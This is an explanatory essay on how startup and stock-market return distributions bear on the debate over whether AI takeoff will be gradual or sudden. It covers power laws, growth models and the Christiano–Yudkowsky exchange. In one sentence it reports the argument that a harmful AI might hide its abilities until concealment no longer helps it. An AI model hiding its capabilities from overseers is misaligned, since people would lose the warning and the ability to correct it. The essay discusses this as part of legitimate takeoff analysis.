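# Startup growth and outcomes as evidence on whether progress is smooth or comes in rare jumps

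## What the question is and the terms it needs

Startups are young companies that try to grow very fast, usually with investors' money and a product that nobody has sold before. Much of that money is venture capital, which funds invest in many startups in exchange for shares, expecting to lose money on most and earn it back on a few. The results are extremely unequal, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what this means. Some take it as a sign that progress in general comes in rare jumps, so AI too may go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little in between. Others reply that the winning companies mostly grew step by step, and they expect the same of AI.

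An invented company shows how both sides can look at the same facts. Suppose it sells booking software to dentists, takes in $1 million in its first year and doubles its revenue every year, reaching $64 million in its seventh. No month stands out on a chart of its revenue, because each is about 6 percent above the one before. Suppose also that its investors backed 299 other startups the same year. Those all closed or sold for less than they had raised, and the dental software company is worth more than they returned to investors in total. A chart of all 300 results, ordered from smallest to largest, is a long flat line with a spike at the end.

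The revenue curve shows a path, meaning how one company, technology or field changes over time. The chart of 300 companies shows a spread of outcomes, meaning how results differ between many companies compared at one moment or at the end of their lives. Its spike marks a difference between companies, and could appear even if no company's history included an abrupt change. The two charts don't conflict, but they are easy to confuse because people use "jump" for both a sudden change over time and a large difference between companies.

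### Three meanings of "jump"

Someone who says that progress comes in jumps may mean that a single venture grows suddenly, that outcomes differ enormously between ventures, or that the winner surprised nearly everyone. Famous successes often seem to fit all three. An example of ten hypothetical companies over ten years is enough to distinguish these meanings.

Suppose each of the ten companies builds a toll bridge. They earn nothing for four years, then the bridges open in the fifth year and each company earns $10 million a year from then on. Each company's earnings jump, but all ten end up equal, and the jump surprises nobody because the opening date was publicly posted in advance.

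Now suppose the ten companies each have $100,000 of yearly revenue. Nine grow by 10 percent a year and one doubles every year. After ten years, the nine have yearly revenue of about $260,000 each and the fast one has about $102 million, close to 98 percent of the combined total. No company's revenue makes a sudden jump. If the growth rates hold steady, anyone who can check the books after the first year can predict the result.

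Surprise can also occur without sudden jumps or large differences in outcome. If ten companies grow steadily and each finishes with between $9 million and $11 million, the result is still a surprise when the top company is the one every analyst had ranked last.

A jump, in the strict sense, is a change in one step that is much larger than the earlier path would lead one to expect. Only the bridges meet this definition, because four years of zeros would lead one to expect another zero, regardless of the sign by the road. Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on whose path is being measured. A company may improve its product evenly in private for five years and then release something far ahead of every rival. The company's own path is smooth, but the quality of the best product on the market jumps on the day of release.

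### Measures of growth and inequality

Investors usually describe outcomes by the return multiple, which is the amount an investment paid back divided by the amount put in. A fund that puts in $1 million and gets back $20 million has a multiple of 20. A multiple below 1 is a loss.

A young company's growth is usually measured by its revenue, often stated as a run rate, which is recent revenue, normally a month's, scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $5 million in March has a run rate of $60 million, though it may have earned far less than that over the past twelve months. Run rates show changes quickly, but one unusually good month can inflate them.

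Growth is easier to judge on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is the same size, so going from $1 million to $2 million is as large a step as going from $100 million to $200 million. Steady doubling makes a straight line on this scale, and a jump makes a break in the line. Smooth growth can still be very steep. On an ordinary scale, the dentists' software company seems to jump in its last two years, when it adds $48 million of its $64 million, although its growth rate never changed.

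A spread of outcomes has a heavy tail when extreme results are common enough to make up much of the total. Wealth has one, since the richest of a thousand adults may own a large part of the group's wealth, while height does not, since the tallest accounts for barely more than a thousandth of the group's combined height. A power law is a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x^(-a), where a is called the tail exponent. If a is 2, results above $200 million are a quarter as common as results above $100 million, and if a is 1, they are half as common. A smaller exponent means more inequality. At 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, so in practice the average of a sample tends to keep climbing as the sample grows and takes in larger winners. Venture writers often quote a + 1 and call it alpha, so their alpha of 2 is a tail exponent of 1.

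### Takeoff and the two views of it

The debate about AI is over the path that AI's effect on the world will take. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Later writers use "slow" much more loosely, and a takeoff they call slow may last only a few years.

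Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the main defender of the gradualist view, which holds that slightly weaker AI with nearly as large effects will come before powerful AI. He set out the argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Most things people try to build have a slightly worse version that is easier to build. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will make the worse one first. The argument depends on both conditions. Christiano grants that a large, well-funded team can leap ahead in a field where only a few hobbyists worked before. But he claims that leaps become rarer as a field grows and the stakes rise, and that by the time AI can transform the world, it will be a huge industry in which people have already tried the easy improvements.

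Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, defends the discontinuity view that AI may go from modest to overwhelming effects without such intermediate stages. Some participants in the debate call people on this side "catastrophists". Yudkowsky doesn't deny that every machine has precursors, but he argues that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect.

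Yudkowsky's clearest example is the nuclear pile, an early reactor. A pile's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, roughly the number of further fissions that each fission sets off. The reaction dies away if the factor is 0.999 but grows by itself if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky points out that an hour before the first pile went critical, it was almost critical and of little use to anyone. He sees the same pattern in human evolution, where a fairly small change to an ape's brain led to spaceships, and he expects it again once AI can improve its own design. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI companies are constantly trying to make AI useful. He also argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it.

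Yudkowsky and Christiano can agree that the technology advances in small steps and still disagree about takeoff. They differ over how those steps turn into effects and over how many large ideas are still missing. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected AI as general as human intelligence to need at least one more big insight, while Christiano saw most of the remaining work as a long accumulation of small ones.

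### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano put the disagreement in measurable terms. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. Christiano therefore expects a period of roughly 19 percent growth, long enough for people to notice, before growth reaches 100 percent.

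History mostly fits this pattern. An exception would be a doubling of world output that did not follow an earlier doubling over four times as many years. AI Impacts estimates that this happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output figures for those millennia are very rough, but the exceptions fall in the period when farming spread, one of the few past changes on the scale that both men expect from AI. Alexander reports that Christiano himself gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, the case in which his criterion fails.

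The criterion can fail even if AI itself never jumps. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. If everything else stays at 100 while the AI part quadruples every year, from 0.25 to 1, 4, 16, 64 and then 256, total output rises from about 100 to 164 in the first four years, which is less than a doubling. It then more than doubles in the fifth year, to 356. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but it is too small to raise the total much until near the end.

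Yudkowsky has further reasons to expect no AI-driven four-year doubling of world output. Regulation may keep useful AI out of the economy for years. For example, the technology for self-driving cars may exist well before people are allowed to buy one. An AI that means harm may also hide its abilities until hiding them no longer helps it. He therefore expects world output to stay near its usual trend until a sudden end, and considers it a poor indicator of AI progress. An AI-driven four-year doubling would be hard to reconcile with his view, but the lack of one would not by itself show that AI had jumped.

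### How startups came into the 2021 discussions

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this question in writing on a Discord server over several days, with a number of colleagues joining in. Much of the exchange was what Alexander calls reference class tennis, in which one player says AI will be like the Industrial Revolution and the other says it will be like the atomic bomb. Startups were one of these comparisons. Yudkowsky used them, with Amazon among his examples, to argue against the idea that near-copies of a great success have nearly as much effect. Other participants asked whether AI research still holds secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's word for important truths that can be found but that few people know. Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered a bet on the income from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, but did not agree on terms. Smooth exponential growth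 would have supported Christiano's view, and jumpier growth Yudkowsky's.

"Jump" has different senses in these examples. The lack of a near-Amazon concerns the spread of outcomes, while a secret would explain why a winner surprises people. Only the Codex bet was directly about the path of progress over time.

The answer mainly affects how much warning people would have before transformative AI arrives. In a gradual takeoff, Alexander writes, people can see that a huge change is under way before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test AI systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to act, though the outcome then depends on the usual messy competition among states and companies. In a sudden takeoff, most people may still think transformative AI is thirty years away just before it arrives. Researchers would have to develop methods for making it safe beforehand, without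 trial and error, and whoever built the first such system would control the process. People who expect a gradual takeoff therefore have reason to work on policy and institutions, while those who expect a sudden one have reason to work now on the technical problem of making AI safe.

People get warning from smooth progress only if they are watching the right quantity. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year while outsiders can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Yudkowsky doubted that even a visible trend would help much. He gave the example of Covid, whose waves were fairly predictable in the short run, yet rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

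## How unequal startup outcomes are

The most complete record of what early investors get back comes from Norway, where companies report their shareholders and every purchase, sale and liquidation of their shares to the tax authorities. *Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) uses these records to study angel investors, private individuals who put their own money into young companies they did not found. It counts any stake of at least 10,000 kroner, or about $1,700. It covers 86,585 investments by 76,338 people in companies founded between 2004 and 2017, and follows them to the end of 2018. Tax records largely avoid two problems with other sources. Investors who answer surveys tend to be the successful ones, and commercial databases often lose track of companies that fail.

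Most of the investments lost money. Among the 45,180 that investors had cashed out or written off, at least in part, by the end of 2018, 35 percent paid back nothing, and the median paid back 32 cents on the dollar. About a quarter returned more than the investor had put in. One in twenty returned at least 8.4 times the money and one in a hundred at least 51 times, which raised the average to 2.4 times. When Karlsen and colleagues included the stakes that investors still held, valued at the latest share price, the average was 2.0 times.

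If every investor had put in the same amount, the top one percent of cashed-out deals would have produced at least a fifth of all the money paid back. The true share is probably higher, because these figures cap the most extreme half percent of results.

Some angels consistently did better than others. On a logarithmic scale, about 41 percent of the variation in multiples was between investors rather than between deals by the same investor. But nine in ten investors made only one investment, so for them the investor's effect can't be separated from the deal's. Among those with two or more, the figure was 34 percent. The differences between investors could come from skill, or from lasting differences in taste or access to deals, which would look the same in the data.

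Karlsen and colleagues ranked angel investors by the returns that their wealth, experience and connections predicted. The top third lost money about as often as the bottom third, but they were 1.9 percentage points more likely to land a deal in the top 5 percent. Angels who had sat on the board of another company in the same industry also tended to back better firms, so they may have known something that other investors didn't.

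### AngelList's deals and the tail exponent

Many of the Norwegian companies are closer to ordinary small businesses than to Silicon Valley startups. The median company with an angel investor raised only about $17,000 from all its shareholders. AngelList, an American platform where investors pool money to back startups, has data on more typical venture deals. Othman's *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (2020) examines 1,808 investments that the platform's users made before a company's Series C, usually the third funding round after the initial "seed" money. Each investment was at least a year old and had either ended in a sale or changed in value. The top 1% of the profitable investments returned at least 22 times the money invested, and the best returned more than 100 times. Othman fitted a power law to the profitable investments, with a tail exponent of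 about 1.3.

AngelList has a commercial interest in how investors read this result, because it sells broad startup funds. Othman, its researcher, concludes that buying broadly beats picking a few deals. He compared randomly drawn portfolios of ten deals with an equal stake in all 1,808. The equal stake beat 66 percent of the portfolios before fees and 74 percent after fees on both sides. The arithmetic is still sound, because when a few deals earn most of the money, most small portfolios contain none of them.

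In a power law with tail exponent a, the top fraction p of deals holds p^(1 - 1/a) of the total. If the smallest value is 1, a deal must exceed p^(-1/a) to be in that top fraction. The average result above any cutoff is a/(a - 1) times the cutoff, and the average of all results is a/(a - 1), so the top fraction's share is p × p^(-1/a). The top one percent therefore holds about 66 percent of the total at a = 1.1, 35 percent at Othman's 1.3 and 10 percent at a = 2. The total here includes only the deals that follow the power law, which on AngelList excludes those that lost money.

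The formula works only when the exponent a is above 1. At or below 1, sample averages keep climbing as the number of deals grows, because the largest of n results grows roughly as n^(1/a). At a = 1, the best of ten deals returns about ten times the money, and the best of a thousand returns about a thousand times. At a = 0.8, making sixteen times as many deals roughly doubles the typical average return. When a is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so even large samples settle on that average slowly.

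It is hard to say whether the tail exponent for startups is above or below 1. Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture*, by the investor Jerry Neumann, collects sixteen estimates from venture funds, angel investors and company growth data. The table below gives six of them, converted to tail exponents, along with Othman's estimate.

| Data | Tail exponent a | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
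| Venture funds under $100 million, return multiples | 0.68 | average infinite |
| North American angel investments | 0.80 | average infinite |
| Startups in Correlation Ventures' data | 0.88 | average infinite |
| Venture-backed startups, Venture Economics data | 0.97 | average infinite |
| Valuations of private companies worth over $1 billion | 1.13 | 59% |
| Venture funds of $500 million to $1 billion | 1.27 | 38% |
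| AngelList deals before Series C (Othman) | 1.3 | 35% |

Fourteen of Neumann's sixteen estimates of the exponent are below 1, but ten of those are within 0.2 of 1. He worked out many of the figures himself from published summary charts, and puts the error in those at 0.1 to 0.2. He also mixes returns, valuations and revenue growth, assuming all three have about the same exponent. His estimates suggest a value near 1, which he also derives from a simple model of steady growth, but they can't show whether the average is finite.

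The Norwegian results suggest a similar exponent, about 0.9. Results above 51 times were a fifth as common as results above 8.4 times, so frequency fell fivefold as size rose sixfold. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points, and frequency may fall faster among larger results.

AngelList's own research has supported exponents both above 1 and at or below it. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, Othman (2019) argued that missing the best seed deal can cause a "theoretically infinite" amount of regret, which requires an exponent of 1 or less. Six months later he estimated 1.3 for a set of deals that also included later rounds. The two results can be consistent, since seed investors' stakes have longer to grow. But no company can be worth more than the world economy, so the power law must break down at some size. An exponent below 1 therefore means that averages keep climbing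 over the range of deals investors see, not that anyone can expect infinite returns.

### Listed companies

Companies on the stock exchange have already survived the years in which most startups fail, yet their results are also extremely unequal. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, followed 29,754 American stocks from 1926 to 2025. The mean return over a stock's whole time on the market was more than 30,000 percent, while the median stock lost 6.9 percent. In total, the firms created $91 trillion more wealth for their shareholders than Treasury bills (short-term government debt) would have, and 46 of the 29,081 firms accounted for half of it. Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon accounted for 21 percent of the total.

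Concentration has risen. From 1926 to 2016, 89 firms accounted for half of the $43 trillion the market created. The market created another $48 trillion from 2017 to 2025, and 13 firms accounted for half of that.

Bessembinder's finding that 3.7 percent of firms created all the net wealth depends on subtracting other firms' losses from the total gains. About 59 percent of firms did worse than Treasury bills and together lost shareholders $10.7 trillion. The firms that gained created about $102 trillion, and the top 3.7 percent made roughly 90 percent of that. He also subtracts losses in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, which finds that 2.4 percent of firms worldwide account for all of the $75.7 trillion in net wealth that stock markets created from 1991 to 2020.

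Dollar totals also differ from return multiples, because a giant firm that grows by 20 percent can add more wealth than a tiny one that grows a hundredfold. Still, the degree of inequality is similar. If the firms that created wealth followed a power law, the share of the top 46 would imply an exponent just under 1.2, well within the range of the startup estimates.

### Power law or lognormal

It is well established that a few deals earn most of the money, but less certain that returns follow a power law. The main alternative is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the returns form a bell curve. This distribution arises when a company's value goes through many independent percentage changes, because multiplying the changes adds their logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve.

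On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal bends downward, but the bend can be too slight to notice. If the natural logarithms of the return multiples have a standard deviation of s, the lognormal's slope steepens by about 2.3/s² for every tenfold increase in the multiple. For a very wide spread, such as s = 3, it steepens by only about 0.26. A few dozen deals scattered between 10 and 100 times the money invested would rarely be enough to show such a small bend.

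Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman set out the standard tests for a power law in 2009, which require more than a straight-looking line on a chart. Researchers first find the cutoff above which a power law fits best and estimate the exponent from the results above it. They then generate many artificial samples from the fitted power law and check whether the real data stray further from it than these samples do. Finally, they fit a lognormal and other candidates to the same results and compare how probable the data are under each distribution.

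Othman estimated his exponent with software based on these methods, but his case against the lognormal rests mainly on a chart. The lognormal he fitted matches the AngelList deals up to about ten times the money invested, then falls so fast that the best deal would have been virtually impossible. This counts against that particular lognormal, but he fitted it to the overall spread of profitable deals, where small multiples dominate. A lognormal fitted only to the large multiples might do much better. His post gives no error margin for the exponent and no results from the artificial samples or the comparison of probabilities. In *The risk and return of venture capital*, Cochrane (2005) accounted well for venture returns with a model based on the lognormal.

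A power law and a lognormal both allow a few deals to dominate, and they differ mainly in how likely they make results far beyond any in the data. The advice to buy every credible seed deal for fear of infinite regret depends on the power law being right, because a lognormal always has a finite average.

### Problems with the data

Many startup returns are estimates for stakes that investors have not yet sold. AngelList generally values a company at the price in its latest funding round, and usually keeps it at cost if there has been no later round. In Norwegian data, including unsold stakes valued in a similar way raises the median multiple from 0.32 to 1.00 and cuts total losses from 35 to 21 percent, mostly because so many companies have had no later round. The threshold for the top one percent falls from 51 to 40 times the amount invested. Latest-round prices can also be too high, since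 new investors often get better terms than earlier ones, such as first claim on the proceeds of a sale. Counting only finished deals does not solve the problem, because the best and worst Norwegian investments took the longest to resolve.

Failures are also easy to miss. Some databases add a startup's first funding round only once the company has become known. The data firm PitchBook found that the most expensive tenth of seed-stage startups went on to raise a Series A more than half the time, against less than 30 percent for the rest. Othman (2025), in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, attributes this finding to those late additions. Othman looked at more than 6,000 first rounds from 2015 to 2021 that AngelList had recorded as they happened. Of the most expensive tenth, 55 percent later raised money at a price at least 10 percent higher, against 48.5 percent of the others. This gap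 is far smaller than PitchBook's, although the comparison is loose because the two studies measure different kinds of success. Even with complete records, it is not always clear which startups have failed, since many linger for years without growing or closing.

Databases that leave out failed startups overstate the average return. Researchers mostly see a return when a company goes public, is acquired or raises new money, and Cochrane's estimate of the average fell sharply when he corrected for this. The tail exponent is less sensitive to missing failures because it depends only on results above the cutoff, but the estimate is too small if a database misses modest successes more often than huge ones.

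The exponent is also estimated from very few deals. Its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of deals above the cutoff, so an estimate of 1 from 50 deals has a standard error of 0.14. Of the 1,808 AngelList deals, at most 18 can have returned 22 times the money invested or more, because one percent of the profitable deals did.

### Thiel's reading of the figures

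Peter Thiel made about $1.1 billion from a $500,000 investment in Facebook, or about 2,200 times what he put in. In a Stanford class that Reaction Wheel quotes, he said startup outcomes follow "a power law distribution", while bad venture capitalists tend to think that companies start out equal and that some fail while others grow. He concludes that investors should hold only seven or eight companies, each of which could return ten times the money, and that anyone backing a hundred is probably thinking sloppily.

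Thiel and Othman agree that a few winners earn most of the money, but they give opposite advice because they disagree about whether investors can identify those winners in advance. Othman's random portfolios can't refute Thiel, who doesn't recommend choosing at random, and the Norwegian data suggest that some investors do choose better than others. But in further simulations, Othman found that even with some skill, fewer than 10 percent of seed investors would do better over ten years than an investor with a stake in every deal. Bessembinder makes a similar point about listed companies, distinguishing sharply between identifying great stocks in hindsight and identifying them beforehand (Morrow 2026, *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*).

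Prices offer a partial test of whether investors can identify the winners in advance. In the study of 6,000 rounds, Othman found no relation between the price of a seed round and the chance of a tenfold return. The most expensive tenth of startups ranked fifth among the ten groups, and the cheapest tenth ranked sixth. Investors may still have recognized the better companies. A return multiple is measured against the entry price, so if investors pay more for a promising startup, it may do better than its rivals without being a better investment.

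All these figures measure investors' returns, which are a poor guide to technical progress. A slightly better product can win most of a market, so Thiel's multiple of 2,200 does not show that Facebook's software was thousands of times better than a rival's, or that it ever improved abruptly. A technology can also advance quickly while its investors lose money, if competition passes the gains to customers.

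A heavy tail can also arise without a technical breakthrough. It appears among Norwegian companies that typically raised less than the price of a new car. The American stock with the highest return of the past century is Altria, a tobacco company. According to Bessembinder, it returned an average of 16.5 percent a year, so a dollar invested in 1926 grew to $4.4 million by the end of 2025. Vulcan Materials, which sells crushed stone, averaged 14 percent over the same hundred years and turned a dollar into about $500,000. The difference of 2.5 percentage points a year left Altria's investors with almost nine times as much.

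## How steady growth can produce very unequal outcomes

Small differences in growth rate become enormous differences in size when growth compounds. Paul Graham calculates in *Startup = Growth* (2012) that a company growing 5 percent a week is about 12.6 times as large after a year, and one growing 10 percent a week is about 142 times as large. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which funds and advises very young startups. He considers 5 to 7 percent a week good for a startup in its program, and 1 percent a sign that the founders haven't yet worked out what they are doing. If two companies each start with $1,000 a month in revenue and grow at constant rates, after four years the one growing 1 percent a week makes $7,900 a month and the one growing 5 percent a week makes $25 million a month.

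No company keeps up the highest growth rates for long. At 10 percent a week, the same company would be taking in about $400 billion a month after four years. Graham says a successful startup usually follows an S-curve, with little growth at first, then a steep climb, then a slowdown as the company runs into its own limits and those of its market. He writes that the climb's "length and slope determine how big the company will be". Differences in either can produce a heavy tail in company sizes.

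### Neumann's model

In Jerry Neumann's model in Reaction Wheel, companies differ only in how long they grow. Every company starts with a value of 1 and grows at the same continuous rate g, so after T years it is worth e^(gT). Growth stops when the company exits, which for investors usually means a sale or a stock market listing. A company's chance of exiting in the next month doesn't depend on its age, so the chance that it is still growing after t years is e^(-t/i), where i is the average time to exit.

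A company is worth more than x at exit if it has grown for longer than ln(x)/g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance of that is e^(-ln(x)/(gi)) = x^(-1/(gi)), which is a power law with tail exponent a = 1/(gi).

Neumann uses the rules of thumb that venture investors hold a company for four years on average and expect it to grow about 30 percent a year, a continuous rate of 0.26. The product gi is then 1.04 and the exponent a is about 0.96, close to many of the exponents he collected from real returns. At this rate a company takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, and about 11 percent of companies last that long. About 11 percent of those last another nine years and grow tenfold again, so about 1.2 percent of all companies end up worth more than 100 times their starting value.

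The same essay quotes a 2005 article by Benoit Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb, who wrote that "the economic world is driven primarily by random jumps". But Neumann's own model produces the heavy tail without jumps.

The close match with real exponents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's exponent depends heavily on the growth rate. At 50 percent a year, it would be about 0.6. At 7.5 percent, roughly Neumann's figure for the average small American business, it would be about 3.5, and only about one company in eight million would exceed 100 times. Neumann calls the model simplistic and points out that real growth slows as companies get larger. He also applies it only to companies that return more than investors put in, so it doesn't explain the many failures.

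The mathematics is much older than venture capital data. Neumann refers readers to the physicist Mark Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, which describes the same mechanism in populations of organisms that grow exponentially and die out at random times. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) applies a version with random daily growth to county case counts. Counties differ partly because their outbreaks began at different times, so one county can have a thousand times as many cases as another without having had a sudden surge.

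### Three populations with the same outcomes

A heavy tail can come from differences in how long companies grow, differences in how fast they grow, or real jumps. Three invented populations of 10,000 companies each show why final values alone can't distinguish these causes.

In the equal-rates population, every company follows Neumann's model, growing at a continuous rate of 0.26 for a random time that averages four years. In the equal-ages population, every company grows for exactly eight years at its own constant rate. The rates are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.13, so most companies grow slowly and a few grow very fast. In the one-leap population, a company's value stays at 1 until a single day, when it is multiplied by a random factor drawn from a power law with exponent 0.96.

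The spread of outcomes is the same in all three populations. If a company grows steadily, its total log growth is its rate times its time. If it grows in one leap, the total is the logarithm of that leap. In each population, this total follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.04. The median company roughly doubles, and about 120 of the 10,000 exceed 100 times their starting value. An investor who saw only the final multiples could not tell which population they came from, no matter how many companies there were.

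The 120 big winners have a different history in each population. In the equal-rates population, each winner has grown 30 percent a year for nearly 18 years. In the equal-ages population, each has grown at least 78 percent a year for eight years. In the one-leap population, each became at least a hundred times more valuable in a day.

*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes several routes to a power law besides these three. In one, preferential growth, each item gains new observations in proportion to the number it already has, as when a much-cited paper attracts more citations.

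### Why one growth rate is not enough

Eighteen years is longer than the ten years Neumann assumes a venture fund lasts, and in ten years a company growing at his rate reaches only about 13 times its starting value. Othman's 2019 analysis used deals from AngelList's first seven years or so. A company growing at Neumann's rate would have grown sixfold in that time, but the platform's best early-stage investment had already returned more than 100 times the money. Thiel's return of 2,200 times his money on Facebook would have taken almost 30 years at Neumann's rate, longer than Facebook has existed.

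A faster shared growth rate doesn't solve the problem. The exponent depends only on the product gi, so faster growth with proportionally earlier exits would keep the exponent the same. But for companies to grow 100-fold in seven years, they would all have to grow 93 percent a year and exit after 19 months on average, which is far from the rules of thumb that made the model plausible.

Graham says slow-growing technology companies tend not to get as big as fast-growing ones, which is another reason to doubt that the biggest winners are simply the companies that grew for longest. He notes that a company growing 1 percent a week for 19 years would in principle get as big as one growing 5 percent a week for four years, but says this rarely happens in technology.

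The model also depends on unusually many companies staying private for a very long time. It keeps the chance of an exit constant, but *What Happens After You Make a Seed Investment?* (Othman, 2020) found that the chance rises as an early-stage company ages. If it rose in proportion to age and the average time to exit were still four years, only about one company in five million would reach 100 times at Neumann's growth rate, instead of one in 84. Othman's exits include closures as well as sales, so they don't exactly measure the exit rate used in the model, but even a moderate rise would make the tail much thinner.

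Neumann has still shown that smooth growth can produce a power law. But the more likely explanation for startups is that the winners grew much faster than the rest, at least for a while.

### Growth that slows with age

Abe Othman's 2019 model for AngelList includes the slowdown in growth that Neumann leaves out. In Kauffman Fellows' interview *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), he says that a company can be expected to grow about as much in its first year as in its third and fourth years combined, or in its fourth, fifth and sixth combined. Both comparisons fit a rule in which log growth falls by about a quarter each year.

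If that decline continued, a company that reached 100 times its starting value in eight years would multiply its value by about 3.5 in the first year and 2.6 in the second, then grow 19 percent in the eighth. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of its growth would come in the first two years, and the curve would start steep and gradually flatten, without a sudden jump.

A slowdown makes it even harder to explain the tail by how long companies have been running. If every company grew 30 percent in its first year and then slowed in this way, none would ever reach three times its starting value. The heavy tail therefore has to come mainly from differences in growth rates between companies.

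Othman found that power laws with an infinite average appear only once startups are a little over five years old. The equal-ages population has a similar threshold. Its tail exponent after t years is 1/(0.13t), which is about 1.9 at four years and falls to 1, where the average becomes infinite, after about 7.7 years. The growth rates never change, but the gap between fast and slow companies widens every year. An investor who compared the companies at four years and again at eight would find them far more unequal the second time and might conclude that some had leapt ahead in between.

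These figures come from a model, not from direct measurement of very large returns. Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, say that the 2019 report fitted a theoretical model to AngelList's data. For further support, they examined the portfolios of 10,665 investors on the platform and found that the average annual return rose by about 0.07 percentage points for each additional company in a portfolio, as one would expect if the theoretical average were infinite. But they acknowledge another possible explanation, that better investors may make more investments. Even if the theoretical average is infinite, that is compatible with all three populations above.

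### Random growth and Gibrat's law

Real companies have good years and bad years. The standard model of this is Gibrat's law, which holds that a company's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size, so a company with ten employees is as likely to grow by 20 percent as one with ten thousand. According to *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails* (Beare and Toda, 2017), Robert Gibrat reached this law in 1931 by assuming that many separate influences each have a small effect on the logarithm of a company's size. Under this assumption, the sizes of companies of the same age follow a lognormal distribution.

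The economist Michał Kalecki pointed out in 1945 that this spread would widen forever if companies never died. Later writers added company births and deaths to the model. When company ages are exponentially distributed, company sizes overall have a power-law tail, even though the sizes of companies of any one age are lognormally distributed.

Random percentage changes produce a lognormal only among investments of the same age. A mixture of ages can have a much heavier tail. The AngelList deals in Othman's chart had been running for different lengths of time, which weakens his case against the lognormal. His chart doesn't rule out ordinary random growth.

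The mathematics of random growth includes Neumann's model as a special case. Let m be the average log growth per year, s the standard deviation of yearly log growth and i the average lifetime. The tail exponent a is then the positive solution of

(s²/2)a² + ma - 1/i = 0.

If growth is perfectly steady, s is 0 and the equation gives a = 1/(mi), which is Neumann's result. Beare and Toda trace this case to a 1957 paper on wealth by Herman Wold and Peter Whittle.

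In the opposite case, m is 0, so there is no upward trend. If s is about 0.735, a typical good year doubles a company's value and a typical bad year halves it. With lifetimes averaging four years, the exponent is again 0.96. About 1.2 percent of these companies reach 100 times their starting value before they exit, taking about nine years on average. They get there through an unusually good run of many small changes rather than a single leap, and about half of them fall back below that level before they exit.

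Swings this large may be realistic for a young startup but not for an established company. Luttmer (2010), in *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth*, found that if a company's growth comes from many independent shocks within it, a few large companies can take hundreds of years to emerge, because the shocks largely cancel out as a company gets bigger. Another version of the paper takes a model that obeys Gibrat's law and fits it to the observed rate of new companies and the tail of company sizes. In this model, the median age of American firms with more than 10,000 employees would be about 750 years, three times the age of the United States. In Luttmer's solution, which resembles Othman's, growth is fast and erratic at first and slows as a company ages.

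A small growth advantage that lasts can also create more inequality than larger changes that soon reverse. Beare and Toda studied the populations of Japanese municipalities from 1970 to 2010, whose tail exponent is about 1.3. When they assumed that each period's growth was independent of the last, their model gave an exponent of 8 or 9, which implies far too little inequality. The model came close to the real figure only when municipalities could keep growing faster or slower for some time. The study covers towns, not startups, but it shows that growth records can rule out a model that final sizes alone could not.

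### The single big jump principle

A very large total sometimes comes from one step. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, 2018) explains that when independent steps have a heavy tail, the chance that their sum exceeds a very large number X is almost the same as the chance that the largest step alone exceeds X. For n steps, each at least 1 and following a power law with exponent a, this chance is about n × X^(-a).

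For example, ten steps with an exponent of 1.5 typically add up to a few dozen. The chance that one of them exceeds 1,000 is about 3 in 10,000, while the chance that two exceed 300 is less than 2 in a million. A total above 1,000 therefore almost always comes from one giant step. If the steps followed a bell curve instead, a very large total would come from many steps that were all somewhat larger than usual.

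The principle applies only to very large totals. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) works out the threshold in the borderline case of a tail exponent of 2. Unusually large sums below the threshold still come from many steps together, while those above it come mainly from a single step.

A venture fund is one example, since its total return is the sum of the returns from its companies. If those returns have a heavy tail, an extraordinary fund probably made most of its money from one company. But this "big jump" is a difference between companies, and the winner may have grown at a steady 78 percent a year for eight years.

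Vezzani and colleagues study the Lévy walk, a physical process with the same feature. A particle moves at a fixed speed and changes direction at random times. When it ends up very far from its starting point, one long stretch usually accounts for most of the distance. The particle covers that stretch, the "jump", at the same speed as all the others.

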